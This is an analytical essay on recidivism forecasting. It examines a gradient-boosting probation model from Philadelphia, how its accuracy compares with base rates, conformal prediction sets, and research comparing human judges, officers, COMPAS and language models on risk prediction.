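Arun Kuchibhotla and Richard Berk had records of 102,555 people who began probation between 2009 and 2013 in a large American city. They don't name the city, but a randomised trial they attribute to its probation department took place in Philadelphia. Each record covers two years. The forecast has three classes: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, and no arrest.

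The 17 predictors came from ordinary administrative records. They cover age, gender, age at first arrest, time since the last violent or weapons arrest, earlier stays in jail and prison, earlier arrests by type of crime, and the current charges. They do not include zip code, which Philadelphia's Model C relied on. Age, the number of earlier jail sentences, the time since the last violent arrest, and age at first arrest together accounted for about half of the model's fit.

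Kuchibhotla and Berk used gradient boosting, which, unlike a random forest, builds decision trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They trained the model on a random half of the records and tested it on the other 51,277.

They also weighted the construction cases to make the model avoid underestimates of risk. For illustration, they supposed that forecasting no arrest for someone whom the police later arrest for violence is five times as bad as the reverse mistake. They set a ratio of two to one for mistaking a future violent arrest for a nonviolent one, and for mistaking a future nonviolent arrest for none. The test half gave these results:

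| What happened | Forecast: no arrest | Forecast: nonviolent arrest | Forecast: violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 18,661 | 8,120 | 3,753 | 30,534 |
| Nonviolent arrest | 3,617 | 10,274 | 2,410 | 16,301 |
| Violent arrest | 682 | 1,009 | 2,751 | 4,442 |
| Total | 22,960 | 19,403 | 8,914 | 51,277 |

Classification error was between 37% and 39% for all three outcomes. The model put 17% of people in the violent class, slightly more than the 15% that Philadelphia's leaders once thought they could supervise closely.

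Kuchibhotla and Berk repeated the random split several times and found similar results, usually a little better. However, every split drew on the same years, and the same person may appear in both halves. The paper describes its records as offenders, but they are probably cases, because many people in Philadelphia's earlier data had more than one case, and 102,555 different people in five years would be surprisingly many. If so, the test may overstate the model's accuracy, as the out-of-bag estimate may have done for Model C.

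### Base rates in place of earlier forecasts

The comparison with earlier practice uses the base rates of the three outcomes:

| Forecast | Wrong if made for everyone | Wrong when the algorithm makes it |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 41% | 19% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 68% | 47% |
| Violent arrest | 91% | 69% |

Kuchibhotla and Berk argue that the base rates represent current practice because a judge had put every one of these people on probation. The judges used no statistical forecasts, but presumably would not have chosen probation for someone they thought a danger to the public. If they implicitly behaved like a Bayes classifier, which always picks the most likely outcome, then their implied forecast for everyone was no arrest, and it was wrong for 41%.

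A sentence is weak evidence of what the judge expected, though. A judge may give a shoplifter probation because the offence is minor, while expecting more shoplifting. Nearly a third of these people had a nonviolent arrest within two years, and nothing in the records suggests that the judges expected no such arrests. The judges were also choosing between probation and custody, whereas the algorithm is meant to help a department choose how closely to supervise people already on probation.

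The data also leave out the people whom judges sent to jail or prison, since they had no conduct on probation to measure. If judges were good at identifying the most dangerous defendants, the comparison excludes the cases in which they used that skill.

The other two rows of the table are more hypothetical. They describe officials who forecast the same outcome for everybody, a nonviolent arrest in one row and a violent arrest in the other. Kuchibhotla and Berk attribute these forecasts to "some other implicit forecasting method" and do not suggest that anyone used such a method.

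According to the paper, the department began forecasting with random forests in 2007 and retrained its model twice over the following decade. It was then considering a major revision. The natural test would have been to compare the new model with the old one on the same people, but the paper reports no such test. The paper's conclusion that the algorithm beats the way officials previously set risk levels therefore concerns a practice the department had already given up.

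The department's use of forecasts may also have affected the outcomes, because by 2009 it was supervising people differently according to their forecasts. If close supervision prevented some arrests or led to others, the model's training data included those effects.

The base rates are best treated as the accuracy of an official who knows nothing about the individual. If officials predicted better than that under earlier practice, the algorithm's gain over them would be smaller than the table suggests.

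### Where the errors went

The fall from 41% to 19% looks as if the algorithm had removed more than half of the errors. It did not, as some arithmetic on the published counts shows. (Neither this calculation nor the ones on costs below are in the paper.)

The algorithm forecast no arrest for 22,960 people, and 4,299 of them (19%) were arrested. An official who forecast no arrest for everyone would have made the same 4,299 errors in this group. The algorithm's error rate for no-arrest forecasts is lower because it did not make that forecast for the other 28,317 people, 58% of whom were arrested. Including them raises the official's error rate to 41%.

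Any difference in the number of errors therefore comes from those 28,317 people. The algorithm was correct for 13,025 of them, and the blanket forecast was correct for 11,873. The 1,152 additional correct forecasts, out of 51,277, raise overall accuracy from 59.5% to 61.8%.

This small gain combines an improvement and a loss. Among people forecast to have a nonviolent arrest, the algorithm was correct in 2,154 more cases than the blanket forecast of no arrest. Among those forecast to have a violent arrest, it was correct in 1,002 fewer cases, because 3,753 of them had no arrest and 2,751 had a violent one.

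The algorithm makes 5.6% fewer errors than the blanket forecast. The parole tables that Schuessler reviewed in 1955 reduced errors by an average of 16% on the same measure, but their builders, unlike the algorithm's, did not accept extra false alarms in order to miss fewer violent crimes.

A later study shows that forecasts can improve on base rates for both outcomes and still make more errors overall. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, forecast arrests for violence in the 21 months after arraignment, the hearing at which a magistrate reads the charges and decides whether to release the person. In their test data for white defendants, forecasts of no violence were wrong 5% of the time, compared with 7.5% using the base rate alone, and forecasts of violence were wrong 85% of the time, compared with 92.5%.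 The counts in their table give an overall accuracy of 72%, with 12,773 errors. Forecasting no violence for everyone would have been 92% accurate, with 3,502 errors.

With two outcomes, even a tool with slight skill produces this pattern, however many people it flags. If the people it flags have a higher rate of violence than average, the people it does not flag must have a lower rate, so both forecasting errors are better than the base rates.

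### Drawing lots

A lottery would produce all three base-rate errors at once. Suppose the department had drawn lots to put 22,960 people in the no-arrest class, 19,403 in the nonviolent class and 8,914 in the violent class. Each class would contain roughly the same mix of outcomes as the whole caseload, so the no-arrest forecast would be wrong 41% of the time, the nonviolent forecast 68% and the violent forecast 91%.

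The lottery would classify 40% of people correctly, compared with 62% for the algorithm. The algorithm gains 22 percentage points over a lottery but only two over a blanket forecast. Which gain is relevant depends on what the department would otherwise do. A department that has to divide its caseload cannot use a blanket forecast to decide whom to see twice a month and whom to see four times a year. If it knows nothing else about people, a lottery is the right benchmark.

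Of the 4,442 cases that eventually had a violent arrest, the lottery would have put about 772 in the top class. The algorithm put 2,751 there, or 3.6 times as many. Model C's out-of-bag ratio was similar, but it fell to 2.3 in the 2001 cohort. A boosted model might also lose some of its advantage when tested on cases from other years, although the outcomes differ slightly, since one model predicts arrests and the other charges.

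No real department drew lots. Officers and judges had information about people, and how well they used it is a question for direct comparisons.

### Counting errors by their cost

Kuchibhotla and Berk designed their model to avoid the errors they considered more serious, so counting all errors equally tests it on something it was not built to do. Their illustrative ratios can serve as weights instead. A missed violent arrest has a weight of 5 if the model forecast no arrest and 2 if it forecast a nonviolent arrest. A missed nonviolent arrest has a weight of 2, and every overestimate has a weight of 1. The paper specifies only the ratio between each mistake and its reverse, so giving all overestimates the same weight is an added assumption.

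The algorithm's total is then 682 × 5 + 1,009 × 2 + 3,617 × 2 + 14,283 × 1 = 26,945. The same sum for the alternatives gives:

| Method | Errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 19,591 | 26,945 |
| "Nonviolent arrest" for everyone | 34,976 | 39,418 |
| "Violent arrest" for everyone | 46,835 | 46,835 |
| Lottery with the algorithm's class sizes | about 30,665 | about 47,600 |
| "No arrest" for everyone | 20,743 | 54,812 |

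Forecasting no arrest for everyone produces almost as few errors as the algorithm but has the highest weighted error in the table, because all its errors are underestimates, which count more heavily. The algorithm's weighted error is half as large, and 32% lower than that of the best constant forecast, which is a nonviolent arrest for everyone.

The 32% is probably the fairer figure for a department that used to supervise everyone alike. Philadelphia's monthly meetings for everybody were closer to treating all its clients as a moderate risk than to treating them all as harmless.

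The gain depends on how the errors are weighted. With equal weights, the algorithm's weighted error is only 5.6% lower than that of the best constant forecast, which in that case predicts no arrest for everyone. With the paper's weights, the gain is 32%. If all three kinds of underestimate are given twice the paper's weights (10, 4 and 4), the gain falls to 15%, and the best constant forecast predicts a violent arrest for everyone. A forecast is most valuable when the agency has reason to treat people differently. It is less valuable to an agency that can supervise everyone lightly because it cares little about missed crimes, or everyone closely because it cares about little else.

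These comparisons hold the forecasts fixed. An agency with other priorities would rebuild the model to suit them, and the new model would probably serve those priorities better. The gain from the arraignment forecasts also depends on how errors are weighted. Berk and his co-authors counted a missed violent arrest as 8 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, their algorithm's weighted error total is 16% lower than that of forecasting no violence for everyone. If a missed violent arrest is less than 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, forecasting no violence for everyone does better.

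Someone who accepts all the counts but rejects the weights can therefore reject most of the measured gain. Kuchibhotla and Berk introduced the weights of 5, 2 and 2 as reasonable for illustration, not as the result of a department's deliberations. In practice, staffing limits kept Philadelphia's ratio to 2.6 to 1. A person who has to attend twice-monthly meetings because of a false alarm might choose an even lower ratio.

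### From a group to one person

Forecasts of no arrest are right 81% of the time, but this is an average over 22,960 people, some of whom the model could barely classify. An officer may mistake it for the chance that a particular client will not be arrested. Kuchibhotla and Berk give the example of someone with estimated probabilities of 0.45 for no arrest, 0.42 for a nonviolent arrest and 0.13 for a violent one. The model forecasts no arrest for this person, just as it would if the first probability were 0.95.

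They propose giving the officer a prediction set, a list of one or more outcomes built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. This probability is called the coverage. A set with one outcome means that the model could make a clear choice at that level of coverage, and a longer set means that it could not. The method for building such sets, conformal prediction, works with any forecasting model:

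1. Take the model's probabilities for a person. One person in the test data had 0.27 for no arrest, 0.54 for a nonviolent arrest and 0.19 for a violent arrest.
2. Give each outcome a score, which is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the less likely outcomes. A nonviolent arrest scores 0.54 + 0.27 + 0.19 = 1, no arrest scores 0.27 + 0.19 = 0.46, and a violent arrest scores 0.19.
3. Do this for all the test cases and keep only the score of the outcome that occurred. This person had no arrest, so the score is 0.46. Whenever the model's first choice was right, the score is 1.
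4. Find the cutoff that the required share of these scores reach. In the probation data, 70% of them reach a cutoff of 0.6, and 95% reach a cutoff of 0.26.
5. For a new person, list every outcome whose score reaches the cutoff.

At 70% coverage, a new client with the same three probabilities would get a set containing only "nonviolent arrest". At 95% coverage, the set would also include "no arrest", because 0.46 is above 0.26. If the new client had no arrest, like the person in the example, only the 95% set would contain the actual outcome.

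The method does not need the model's probabilities to be accurate. Kuchibhotla and Berk deliberately weighted the construction cases to make the model overstate the risk of arrest, so a score of 0.19 does not mean a 19% chance of a violent arrest. Step 4 corrects for this by checking the scores against what happened.

### When the guarantee holds

The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new case and the test cases are equally likely to have come in any order. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the cases are exchangeable, the new person's score is equally likely to take any rank among all the scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the best 95%, however good or bad the model is.

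Kuchibhotla and Berk defend the assumption by arguing that courts try cases one at a time before many different judges, so one person's sentence hardly affects another's. They also argue that no major change in law or procedure altered the mix of people on probation between several years before 2009 and several years after 2013. But a department would use the sets on people who arrive even later, who may behave differently, as may the police.

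Evidence from Chicago suggests that such changes can be large. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, followed 1,057 people from a general sample of the city's children. They built models on those born between 1979 and 1988 and used them to predict arrests from age 17 to 24 among those born in the mid-1990s. The models overpredicted the younger group's risk of arrest by 56% with 35 predictors and by 89% with a short list of classic risk factors. The AUC fell only from 0.73 to 0.71 for the fuller model and from 0.73 to 0.67 for the shorter one.

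The people in these groups were not probationers, and the gap between the groups was 6 to 17 years, longer than a department has to wait to update a model. Still, the error resembles that of the 1938 Illinois parole table, which overstated the risk of later parolees. Conformal prediction does not protect against this error unless the agency recalculates the cutoff using newer cases.

### Average coverage and people with the same record

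The guarantee is also an average over everyone. Kuchibhotla and Berk contrast it with a stronger guarantee for people with the same record, such as 26-year-old men with five earlier arrests, where the sets would contain the actual outcome for about 95 in every 100 such men. With the average guarantee, the sets could be right for 80 in every 100 of these men, as long as they were right more often for other people.

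A stronger guarantee would be more useful to an officer, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that an exact one is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. Hullman and colleagues note that applied researchers still sometimes call conformal sets "personalized". An agency can at least check coverage for groups of cases. In an illustration with a 90% coverage target, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) could establish with 95% confidence only that coverage was at least 80.2% in every narrow range of cases.

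The accuracy of the probation sets varies with the forecast. At 70% coverage, every set for someone forecast arrest-free includes "no arrest" as an outcome, so at least 81% of these sets are right. For people forecast to have a violent arrest, at most 68.5% are right, judging by the published counts. This maximum assumes that every two-outcome set in this group is right and that everyone who did have a violent arrest got a one-outcome set. The true share is probably much lower, so an officer who trusted the 70% label would be too confident about the clients who matter most for public safety.

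Kuchibhotla and Berk's remedy is to calculate a separate cutoff for each of the three forecasts. Each group then gets the intended coverage, but the sets include more outcomes where the model is weakest. At 70% coverage, the set contains a single outcome for everyone forecast to have no arrest, but for nobody forecast to have a violent arrest.

### How many sets give a single answer

With one cutoff for everybody, the sets in the test data had these sizes:

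| Model's first choice | 70% coverage: one outcome | 70%: two | 95% coverage: one outcome | 95%: two | 95%: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 83.5% | 16.5% | 0% | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 72.0% | 28.0% | 0% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Violent arrest | 62.4% | 37.6% | 0% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Everyone | 75.5% | 24.5% | 0% | 68.3% | 31.7% |

The last row is a weighted average of the others. At 70% coverage, three quarters of people have a single forecast outcome. At 95% coverage, nobody does, and almost a third of people have a forecast set that contains all three outcomes, which gives the officer no information. With separate cutoffs for each forecast, 64% of people have a single forecast outcome at 70% coverage and 9% do at 95%.

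The base rates are a benchmark for these figures too. A department with no model could give everyone the set "no arrest or nonviolent arrest" and be right 91.3% of the time. Adding violent arrest to the sets of a randomly chosen 42% of people would raise coverage to 95% and leave 58% with two outcomes. With the algorithm, 68% have two outcomes at the same coverage. At 70% coverage, the department could give 67% of people a one-outcome set without a model, compared with 75.5% with one.

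By this measure, the gain over knowing nothing is again small, for the same reason as before. Coverage gives every miss equal weight, but the model's builders designed it to treat missed violent crimes very differently from other misses.

### What an officer could do with two outcomes

Suppose a new client's set contains two outcomes, "no arrest" and "nonviolent arrest." The set does not show which is more likely, so the officer needs a rule for acting on it. Hullman and colleagues describe several that people use. The officer could form a view of the client first and then check whether it is in the set, or could start from the set and consider only the outcomes it contains. Both rules let the officer use information missing from the records, such as a lost job or a new home.

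A cautious officer could instead prepare for the worst outcome in the set. Hullman and colleagues report a proof that this kind of rule is best for someone who has only the set to go on and wants to limit the worst possible loss. Under the losses used above, the officer would supervise each person according to the most serious outcome in their set. The client in the example would get moderate supervision, which seems sensible. But at 95% coverage, the rule would put at least 41% of people in the whole caseload under the closest supervision, because their sets include a violent arrest. Philadelphia's leaders had limited that share to about 15%.

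A department could also seek more information when a set contains both outcomes. In the arraignment study, Berk and colleagues suggest that magistrates might withhold a decision in such cases until they know more. At 95% coverage, 58% of the white defendants in the test data had a set containing only "no violence", 3% had only "violence", and 39% had both. The ordinary forecast had flagged 28% of them as likely to be violent, so most of those flags lacked support at that level of coverage.

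At 70% coverage, about a quarter of people have two forecast outcomes, so the extra work would be manageable for a probation department. It could interview these people at more length, or start them on moderate supervision and reassess them after a few months, much as Wisconsin rescored its clients every six months. At 95% coverage, the department would have to do one or the other for everybody.

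In *conformal sets and setting recall*, crime analyst Andrew Wheeler (2024) applied the idea to data from the National Institute of Justice's recidivism forecasting competition, with two outcomes and 95% coverage for each. People with a predicted risk below 0.19 got "no recidivism", those above 0.434 got "recidivism", and those in between got both. Wheeler did not find these sets helpful offhand, and would rather use the method to set the share of actual reoffenders that a tool catches, which an agency might reasonably require.

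That fixes one side of the classification error. The forecasting error still depends on the base rate, but an agency that knows that rate can estimate the forecasting error, as Wheeler shows in *Conformal Sets Part 2, Estimating Precision*.

Experiments on how people use prediction sets come mostly from other kinds of work. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which members of the public named objects in photographs, identified emotions in online comments and classified names in sentences. People who saw conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people who always saw the model's top three answers, although both kinds of set had the same coverage. But the sets for the photographs cut 20 possible answers to an average of 1.7, while the probation sets, at similar coverage, cut three possible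 outcomes to an average of 2.3, which gives an officer much less information. The sets may also help decisions about some groups more than others, as Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found in further experiments in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*.

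## Forecasts compared directly with human judgement

Officers and parole board members have read the person's file and often talked to them, which ought to help them predict better than base rates alone would. Researchers can test this by giving people and a statistical tool the same cases and checking both sets of forecasts against what happened. Few such tests involve working officials, and several of the best known used members of the public instead.

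### Parole interviews in Pennsylvania

In the late 1970s Pennsylvania's parole board let researchers record its members' predictions. Carroll, Wiener and colleagues (1982) collected questionnaires on 1,035 cases for *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*. In each case a board member spent 5 to 10 minutes on the file, interviewed the prisoner and filled in the form straight afterwards. The form's 70 or more items included the risk of a future crime, the risk of a dangerous one, and the person's prognosis under supervision.

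The researchers then followed 838 of these people for a year on parole. Courts convicted 10.5% of them of a new crime. The board counted 25.5% as failures, mostly because they had gone back to prison, had absconded or were in custody on a new charge. Carroll and colleagues compared four outcomes with seven earlier judgements: five by the board members, one by prison staff and one by the analyst who summarised the case. None of the judgements significantly predicted any of the outcomes. The largest correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

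The board's research staff also built a statistical model from three facts: the type of offence, the number of past convictions, and minor rule-breaking during the last year in prison. Its correlation with failure was 0.22, which is better than 0.06 but still weak, and the model was right no more often than a forecast that everyone would succeed. The staff also appear to have tested the model on the same parolees they used to build it, whereas the board members had forecast outcomes that were not yet known. The US Parole Commission's Salient Factor Score is a fairer comparison, because its correlation with parole success was about 0.3 in both the sample used to build it and a separate one.

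Carroll and colleagues suspected that the board members had relied too much on conduct in prison. People who broke prison rules went on to break parole rules, but they were no more likely than others to commit new crimes. The follow-up also left out 27% of the people whom the board members rated a high risk and 13% of the rest, because they were never paroled in Pennsylvania. This would weaken any correlation, but most of the high-risk group remained in the data, so it can hardly explain a correlation so close to zero. Close supervision might also have prevented crimes by the people who looked most dangerous, although the researchers knew of little evidence that it did.

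The board members did better at predicting how serious new crimes would be. Among the 88 parolees convicted of new crimes, those they had rated as more prone to assault tended to commit more serious ones, with a correlation of 0.27. Their ratings of alcohol problems were also among the three best predictors of a new conviction. The interviews therefore gave the board members some relevant information, but they used it poorly in their overall forecasts.

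### A thousand federal officers and one man

*Training to See Risk*, by Oleson, VanBenschoten and colleagues, describes an exercise that tested probation officers at four training meetings in 2010 and 2011. The US federal courts were then introducing a new tool called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Three of the paper's four authors worked for the office that had developed the tool.

The officers watched a 24-minute mock interview based on a real case, and read a presentence report and prison release papers. The man was in his fifties and had a long history of methamphetamine addiction and firearms charges, but he now had a job and a stable home and was off drugs. When 1,087 officers rated him using their own judgement, 2% chose low risk, 30% low/moderate, just over half moderate and 17% high. The next day, after training in the PCRA, 1,049 officers used it to score the same video,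 and 91% chose low/moderate and nobody chose high.

Oleson and colleagues call low/moderate the correct answer solely because the PCRA gives the man 6 points out of a possible 18. Their answer does not depend on whether he reoffended. The exercise therefore measured how well officers could reproduce the tool's score after a day's practice on it, and the 91% is not a rate of correct forecasts. No one had told the officers what the four levels meant when they made their first ratings, so some of the disagreement may have come from officers defining the levels differently.

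The first ratings still varied enough to be a problem for an agency. One officer in six would have put this man in the top class, and one in three would have put him in one of the bottom two. Under a system based on officers' judgement, how often he had to report would have depended heavily on which officer he was assigned to.

Inconsistency also makes forecasts less accurate, because the same record cannot justify both a high and a low forecast. The best evidence for this comes from bail decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors that trained a model to predict judges' decisions instead of defendants' conduct. The model did better at reducing crime than the judges it imitated. It applied their usual policy consistently from one case to the next.

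The same review, however, covers a comparison in which judges deciding alone did better than the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for bail decisions. The tool's recommendations had a higher misclassification rate, produced more false positives for reoffending, and were harsher than necessary.

### What the reviews compared

Oleson and colleagues considered the academic debate "long since over". They cited a review of 136 studies in which statistical prediction was 10% more accurate than professional judgement, and another of 67 studies in which it was 17% more accurate at predicting violent or criminal behaviour.

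Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues later examined the evidence behind such statements in a review of earlier reviews. Those reviews had all concluded that structured risk assessments were better than unstructured ones, but none had directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgements. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws in their methods. Many used a legal or administrative decision in place of a recorded prediction, much as Kuchibhotla and Berk treated a sentence of probation as a forecast of no arrest.

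Viljoen's team published the missing analysis in 2025, using only studies that directly compared structured tools with unstructured judgement. The team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose the methods that give the most striking result. This made the test much fairer than earlier ones. According to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*, the structured tools again predicted better.

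Structured methods include structured professional judgement, in which the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then chooses a risk level without adding up points. Palo Alto University also describes an earlier meta-analysis in which such tools were about as accurate as those that calculate a score. Much of the gain over unaided judgement may therefore come from making every assessor consider the same relevant facts, which an agency could do without machine learning.

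### Untrained people against COMPAS

Julia Dressel, then a student at Dartmouth College, and the computer scientist Hany Farid published the best-known challenge to risk tools in 2018. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to make predictions about 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored before trial. Each person read short descriptions of 50 defendants, giving their age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

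Individual survey takers correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend 62% of the time on average. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reported that the majority view of 20 people judging each defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, a difference that was not statistically significant. A formula using only age and the number of past convictions did as well as the majority view or COMPAS. Dressel concluded that the results cast doubt on "the entire effort of predicting recidivism".

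That claim goes too far, because the tie was with the pooled judgements of 20 people, and a probation client has only one officer. Bansak (2018) points out in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods* that individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%, and a single officer may be at either end of that range.

Bansak also compared probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, treating the share of the 20 people who predicted a new crime as the group's probability. The Brier score measures the error in such probabilities as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for a new crime and 0 for none, so lower is better. The group scored 0.240, and statistical models using the same facts scored between 0.203 and 0.211 on the same defendants. Since 47.6% of the defendants reoffended, giving everyone a probability of 47.6% would have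 scored 0.249, only slightly worse than the group.

The group did badly because it was overconfident. A new crime is not 95% likely just because 19 of 20 people predict it, since all 20 have read the same few facts and may make the same mistake. Dressel and Farid never presented the vote shares as probabilities, as Bansak acknowledges. But an agency that wants to choose its own cutoff needs scores that match actual rates, and the statistical models produced such scores on these data.

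### Feedback, base rates and longer descriptions

Dressel and Farid's participants also had an advantage that officers lack: after every answer they learned whether they had been right. A probation officer may wait two years to find out, or never hear. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied the conditions. Some participants got feedback and others did not. The researchers also used outcomes with different base rates, including violent rearrest in the same county. For the Florida data, the shares of correct forecasts were:

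| | Any rearrest | Violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own model | 68% | 89% |
| "No rearrest" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

The first column reproduces the 2018 result, and feedback made little difference there. In the second column, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS. They predicted violent rearrest much too often, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare it was.

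COMPAS's 89% is unimpressive, though, because predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence gives the same figure. The column shows how much people overestimate the chance of a rare outcome. For supervision, it matters more whether they can pick out the riskiest clients, which Lin and colleagues also tested.

They used two other sets of records, from a midwestern and a southwestern state, where staff had assessed people with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire covering matters such as work, drinking and criminal history. Some participants saw only the five basic facts from the original study. Others also saw ten more risk factors from the questionnaire, put into words, for instance that someone "has a serious drinking problem that interferes with work". The researchers then ranked everyone by predicted risk and counted how many of the actual reoffenders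 were in the riskier half. These are the results for the longer descriptions, without feedback:

| | Midwestern state | Southwestern state |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and base rate | Rearrest, 29% | Return to custody, 9% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |
| People | 57% | 58% |
| LSI-R | 62% | 74% |
| The researchers' own model | 66% | 80% |

If an agency in the southwestern state had closely supervised the half of its caseload that the LSI-R ranked as riskier, it would have covered 74 of every 100 people who later returned to custody. Using the participants' forecasts instead, it would have covered 58. With only the five basic facts, participants generally ranked defendants about as well as the tools did. The ten extra facts improved the statistical model's ranking but hardly helped the participants.

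Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. The two experiments conflict less than the dispute suggests, because people predicted about as accurately as the tools when a few facts held most of the useful information, and less accurately when they had more to combine. A presentence report is much longer than any of these descriptions and contains much that is unrelated to risk, which favours the tools. However, neither experiment tested probation officers, who have training and experience that the participants lacked.

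### Language models on the same task

More recent tests have used language models instead of human judges. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) gave Dressel and Farid's 1,000 descriptions to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo and asked them the same question as the human participants. None of the three was more accurate than the people or COMPAS, although on average they came within two percentage points of COMPAS. All three predicted new crimes more often than new crimes occurred.

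Their answers also changed with details that should not matter. Adding a photograph of a face altered the predictions, apparently regardless of what the picture showed. An instruction to avoid discrimination could sharply reduce the number of people a model predicted would reoffend. An agency would have to settle on the exact wording of its question and test it as it would any other tool.

Newer models have done better with more detailed material. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) asked seven language models to judge the risk of rearrest from the transcripts of 113 parole hearings. Without being trained on arrest outcomes, GPT-5 outperformed a machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. With only 113 people in the sample, an AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, even if half of them had been rearrested.

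The hearing transcripts probably matter as much as the model. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model predicted reoffending from the ordinary variables in a set of court records, and its predictions added nothing to what those variables already explained. The variables were themselves poor predictors in that case, but a hearing may bring out plans, relationships and attitudes that databases do not capture.

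GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions, which is a serious drawback when someone has to justify a decision to the person it affects. Agreement between models does not prove that they are accurate, as was also true of agreement among the federal officers. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study with invented cases, found that language models agreed with one another more than human experts did and gave higher risk scores. Because the cases were invented, there were no reoffending outcomes to show whether the models or the experts were more accurate.

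### When officers overrule the tool

In practice, officers usually see a tool's result and can override it, so an agency needs to know whether their overrides improve the forecasts.

When officers override a tool's risk level, their new level is generally not more accurate. Researchers have published at least 21 studies of overrides, covering eight tools for adults and young people. In the studies that separately analysed people whose levels were changed, the average AUC was 0.67 for the tool's original levels and 0.59 for the officers' new ones. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.64 to 0.71 and 0.54 to 0.65, barely overlap. Research on the PCRA in federal supervision and on the LS/CMI, a successor to the LSI-R, has produced similar findings.

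When officers depart from a risk score, they mostly place people at a higher level than the score indicates. This is especially likely for people convicted of sex offences, both in the federal system and in studies of the LS/CMI. Some of the federal increases follow written policy, so not all of them are evidence about individual officers' judgement.

In the exercise with the videotaped interview, about two thirds of the officers also rated the man above his PCRA level. Oleson and colleagues give a plausible reason. An officer may face an inquiry for underestimating a client who then commits a serious crime, but overestimating a client has almost no consequences for the officer. Many officers also doubt the tools. In a 1996 Oklahoma survey cited by Oleson and colleagues, only 15% thought risk instruments were more accurate than officers' judgement.

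The fall in AUC may exaggerate the harm, however. Suppose officers raise a group of people rated low or moderate risk to the top level. Everyone in the group now has the same rating, so the AUC within it is 0.5, even if the officers were right about all of them. A better test is to compare reoffending rates. If 10% of people rated low reoffend and 40% of those rated high do, then about 40 of every 100 people moved from low to high should reoffend if the officers are right, and about 10 if the tool is. But closer supervision may distort this comparison by preventing some crimes or exposing more of them.

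Some overrides are not really forecasts, either. An officer may accept that a man convicted of a sex offence is unlikely to be arrested again, but still want to see him often because a second offence would do so much damage. That is a choice about the cost ratio, and measuring predictive accuracy cannot show that it is wrong. But an agency can make that choice openly for everybody, as Wisconsin did with its rule for assaultive offences. Leaving it to each officer brings back the inconsistency the tool was meant to remove.

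### Facts the tool lacks

The best argument for discretion is that officers can consider rare but decisive facts that a model would miss. A client with a low score might tell an officer that he has bought a gun and means to use it on his former wife, or one with a high score might have just had a disabling stroke. Too few past cases contain such facts for a model to learn from them, and the records may have no field for them. *Clinical versus actuarial judgments criminal justice decisions* argues on these grounds for combining human judgement with statistical tools, and adds that an assessor can take account of a person's demeanour.

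The argument is sound for the gun and the stroke, but it cannot justify many overrides, because such decisive facts are by definition uncommon. Officers in Wisconsin departed from the scale in about 12% of cases, which would be 120 overrides in a caseload of 1,000. If ten clients have a decisive fact that the tool lacks, and officers catch all ten, the other 110 overrides rest on ordinary impressions. If the officers' levels in those 110 cases are right ten percentage points less often than the tool's, they lose 11 correct ratings, which is more than the ten they gained.

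Demeanour is a weaker case. Pennsylvania's board members met every prisoner, and their view of the person's credibility affected their other ratings, but those ratings had almost no relationship to the person's behaviour on parole. GPT-5's results with hearing transcripts suggest that such conversations contain useful information, so the difficulty may be weighing it consistently.

An agency can keep the benefit of discretion and reduce its drawbacks by limiting overrides to cases where the officer can name a fact that the tool does not already include. If officers keep citing the same fact, the agency should add it to the model, as Philadelphia's department did with juvenile records.

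Officers could also make their own forecast before they see the tool's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for pooling human and machine judgements formed independently, and Dressel and Farid's figures show why this might help. The majority vote and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of defendants. Their overall accuracy rates, 67% for the majority vote and 65% for COMPAS, imply that they were right about 73% of the time when they agreed. When they disagreed, the majority vote was right in 53% of cases and COMPAS in 47%, so neither was very reliable. An agency could use such disagreements to decide which clients need a longer interview or a second opinion.

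## Machine learning compared with older scoring tools

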